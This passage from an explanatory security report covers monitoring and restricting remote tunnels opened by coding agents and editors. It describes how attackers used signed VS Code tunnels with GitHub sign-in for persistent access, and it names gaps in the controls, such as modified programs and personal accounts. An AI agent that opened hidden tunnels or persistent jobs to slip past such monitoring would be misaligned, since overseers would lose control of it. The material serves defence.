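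False alarms can outnumber real attacks. Suppose developers at a large company have their agents open 20 harmless tunnels a week, and an intruder opens one a year. An alert for every tunnel would catch the intruder, but 1,040 of the year's 1,041 alerts would be false. The company might be tempted to ignore tunnels opened by trusted agents, but then it would also miss the intruder's.

Elastic advises against that. It recommends keeping the alerts for tunnels, exposed passwords and persistent background jobs, and treating the fact that an agent launched a program as context. A company could also reduce false alarms by giving developers an approved way to share a local service, which would make any other tunnel stand out more.

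### What companies do about editor tunnels

Companies have already dealt with a similar problem in VS Code's Remote Tunnels, which several espionage groups have used to control victims' machines. Microsoft's *Developing with Remote Tunnels* explains that both ends sign in with the same account and make outbound connections to Microsoft's cloud. The two ends encrypt their traffic to each other inside the tunnel, so a company's proxy may be able to block the tunnel but probably can't read the commands it carries.

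*Operation Digital Eye*, by Milenkoski and Martire, describes how the attackers used VS Code in the 2024 attacks on IT providers in southern Europe. They brought their own copy, which carried Microsoft's genuine signature, and set it to open a tunnel whenever Windows started. They signed in with GitHub accounts. The paper notes that application control and firewalls typically allow both programs signed by Microsoft and connections to Microsoft's cloud.

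*Darktrace Identifies Campaign Targeting South Korea Leveraging VS Code for Remote Access* (Gould, 2026) describes a more recent campaign with apparent links to North Korea. A script disguised as a government document downloaded VS Code from Microsoft and opened a tunnel, which the attackers could authorise from their GitHub account.

Microsoft gives companies several ways to restrict VS Code tunnels. The simplest is to block the tunnel service's domain on the company's network, which works even if an attacker brings their own copy of VS Code. The 2024 intruders had broken into web and database servers, where few people would have needed an editor tunnel, so blocking the domain there would have disrupted very little work. Like other network rules, the block doesn't protect a laptop used at home without a VPN. A company can block a coding agent's remote control feature the same way only if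 the vendor gives that feature its own domain, or if the company's proxy can decrypt the traffic and identify those requests.

On Windows, a company can also set a policy on each machine. Microsoft's *Configure and deploy Group Policy Administrative Templates for Dev Tunnels* lists options to turn tunnels off, forbid anonymous access, or accept only accounts from chosen organisations. The last option would presumably have blocked the GitHub accounts in both campaigns. But these policies don't cover Macs or Linux machines, and an attacker could use a modified program that ignores them.

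Microsoft's sign-in service can check the device as well. *Configure conditional access policies for Dev tunnels* explains how a company using Microsoft's Dev Box cloud development machines can refuse connections from unmanaged devices or unfamiliar addresses. Users can avoid these rules by creating a tunnel outside the Dev Box service, unless the policy on the machine also limits which organisations' accounts it accepts.

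For tunnels that get past these restrictions, MITRE's *Remote Access Tools* (2025) recommends looking for the file VS Code creates when it sets up a tunnel, connections to Microsoft's tunnel servers, and the editor starting in tunnel mode. These signs are specific to tunnels, so they should produce fewer false alarms than an alert for every program a coding agent launches. They are most useful on machines where nobody has a reason to open a tunnel.

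GitHub now offers similar restrictions for its coding agent, Copilot. Since July, companies have been able to choose which machines may host remotely controlled sessions (GitHub, *Limit remote control to managed devices*, 2026). They can turn remote control off on a machine or require employees to authorise it through the company's single sign-on. A company can attach the setting to its employees' accounts or install it on their devices. Like Anthropic's server-managed settings, the account version presumably doesn't apply to an employee who uses a personal account on a work laptop.
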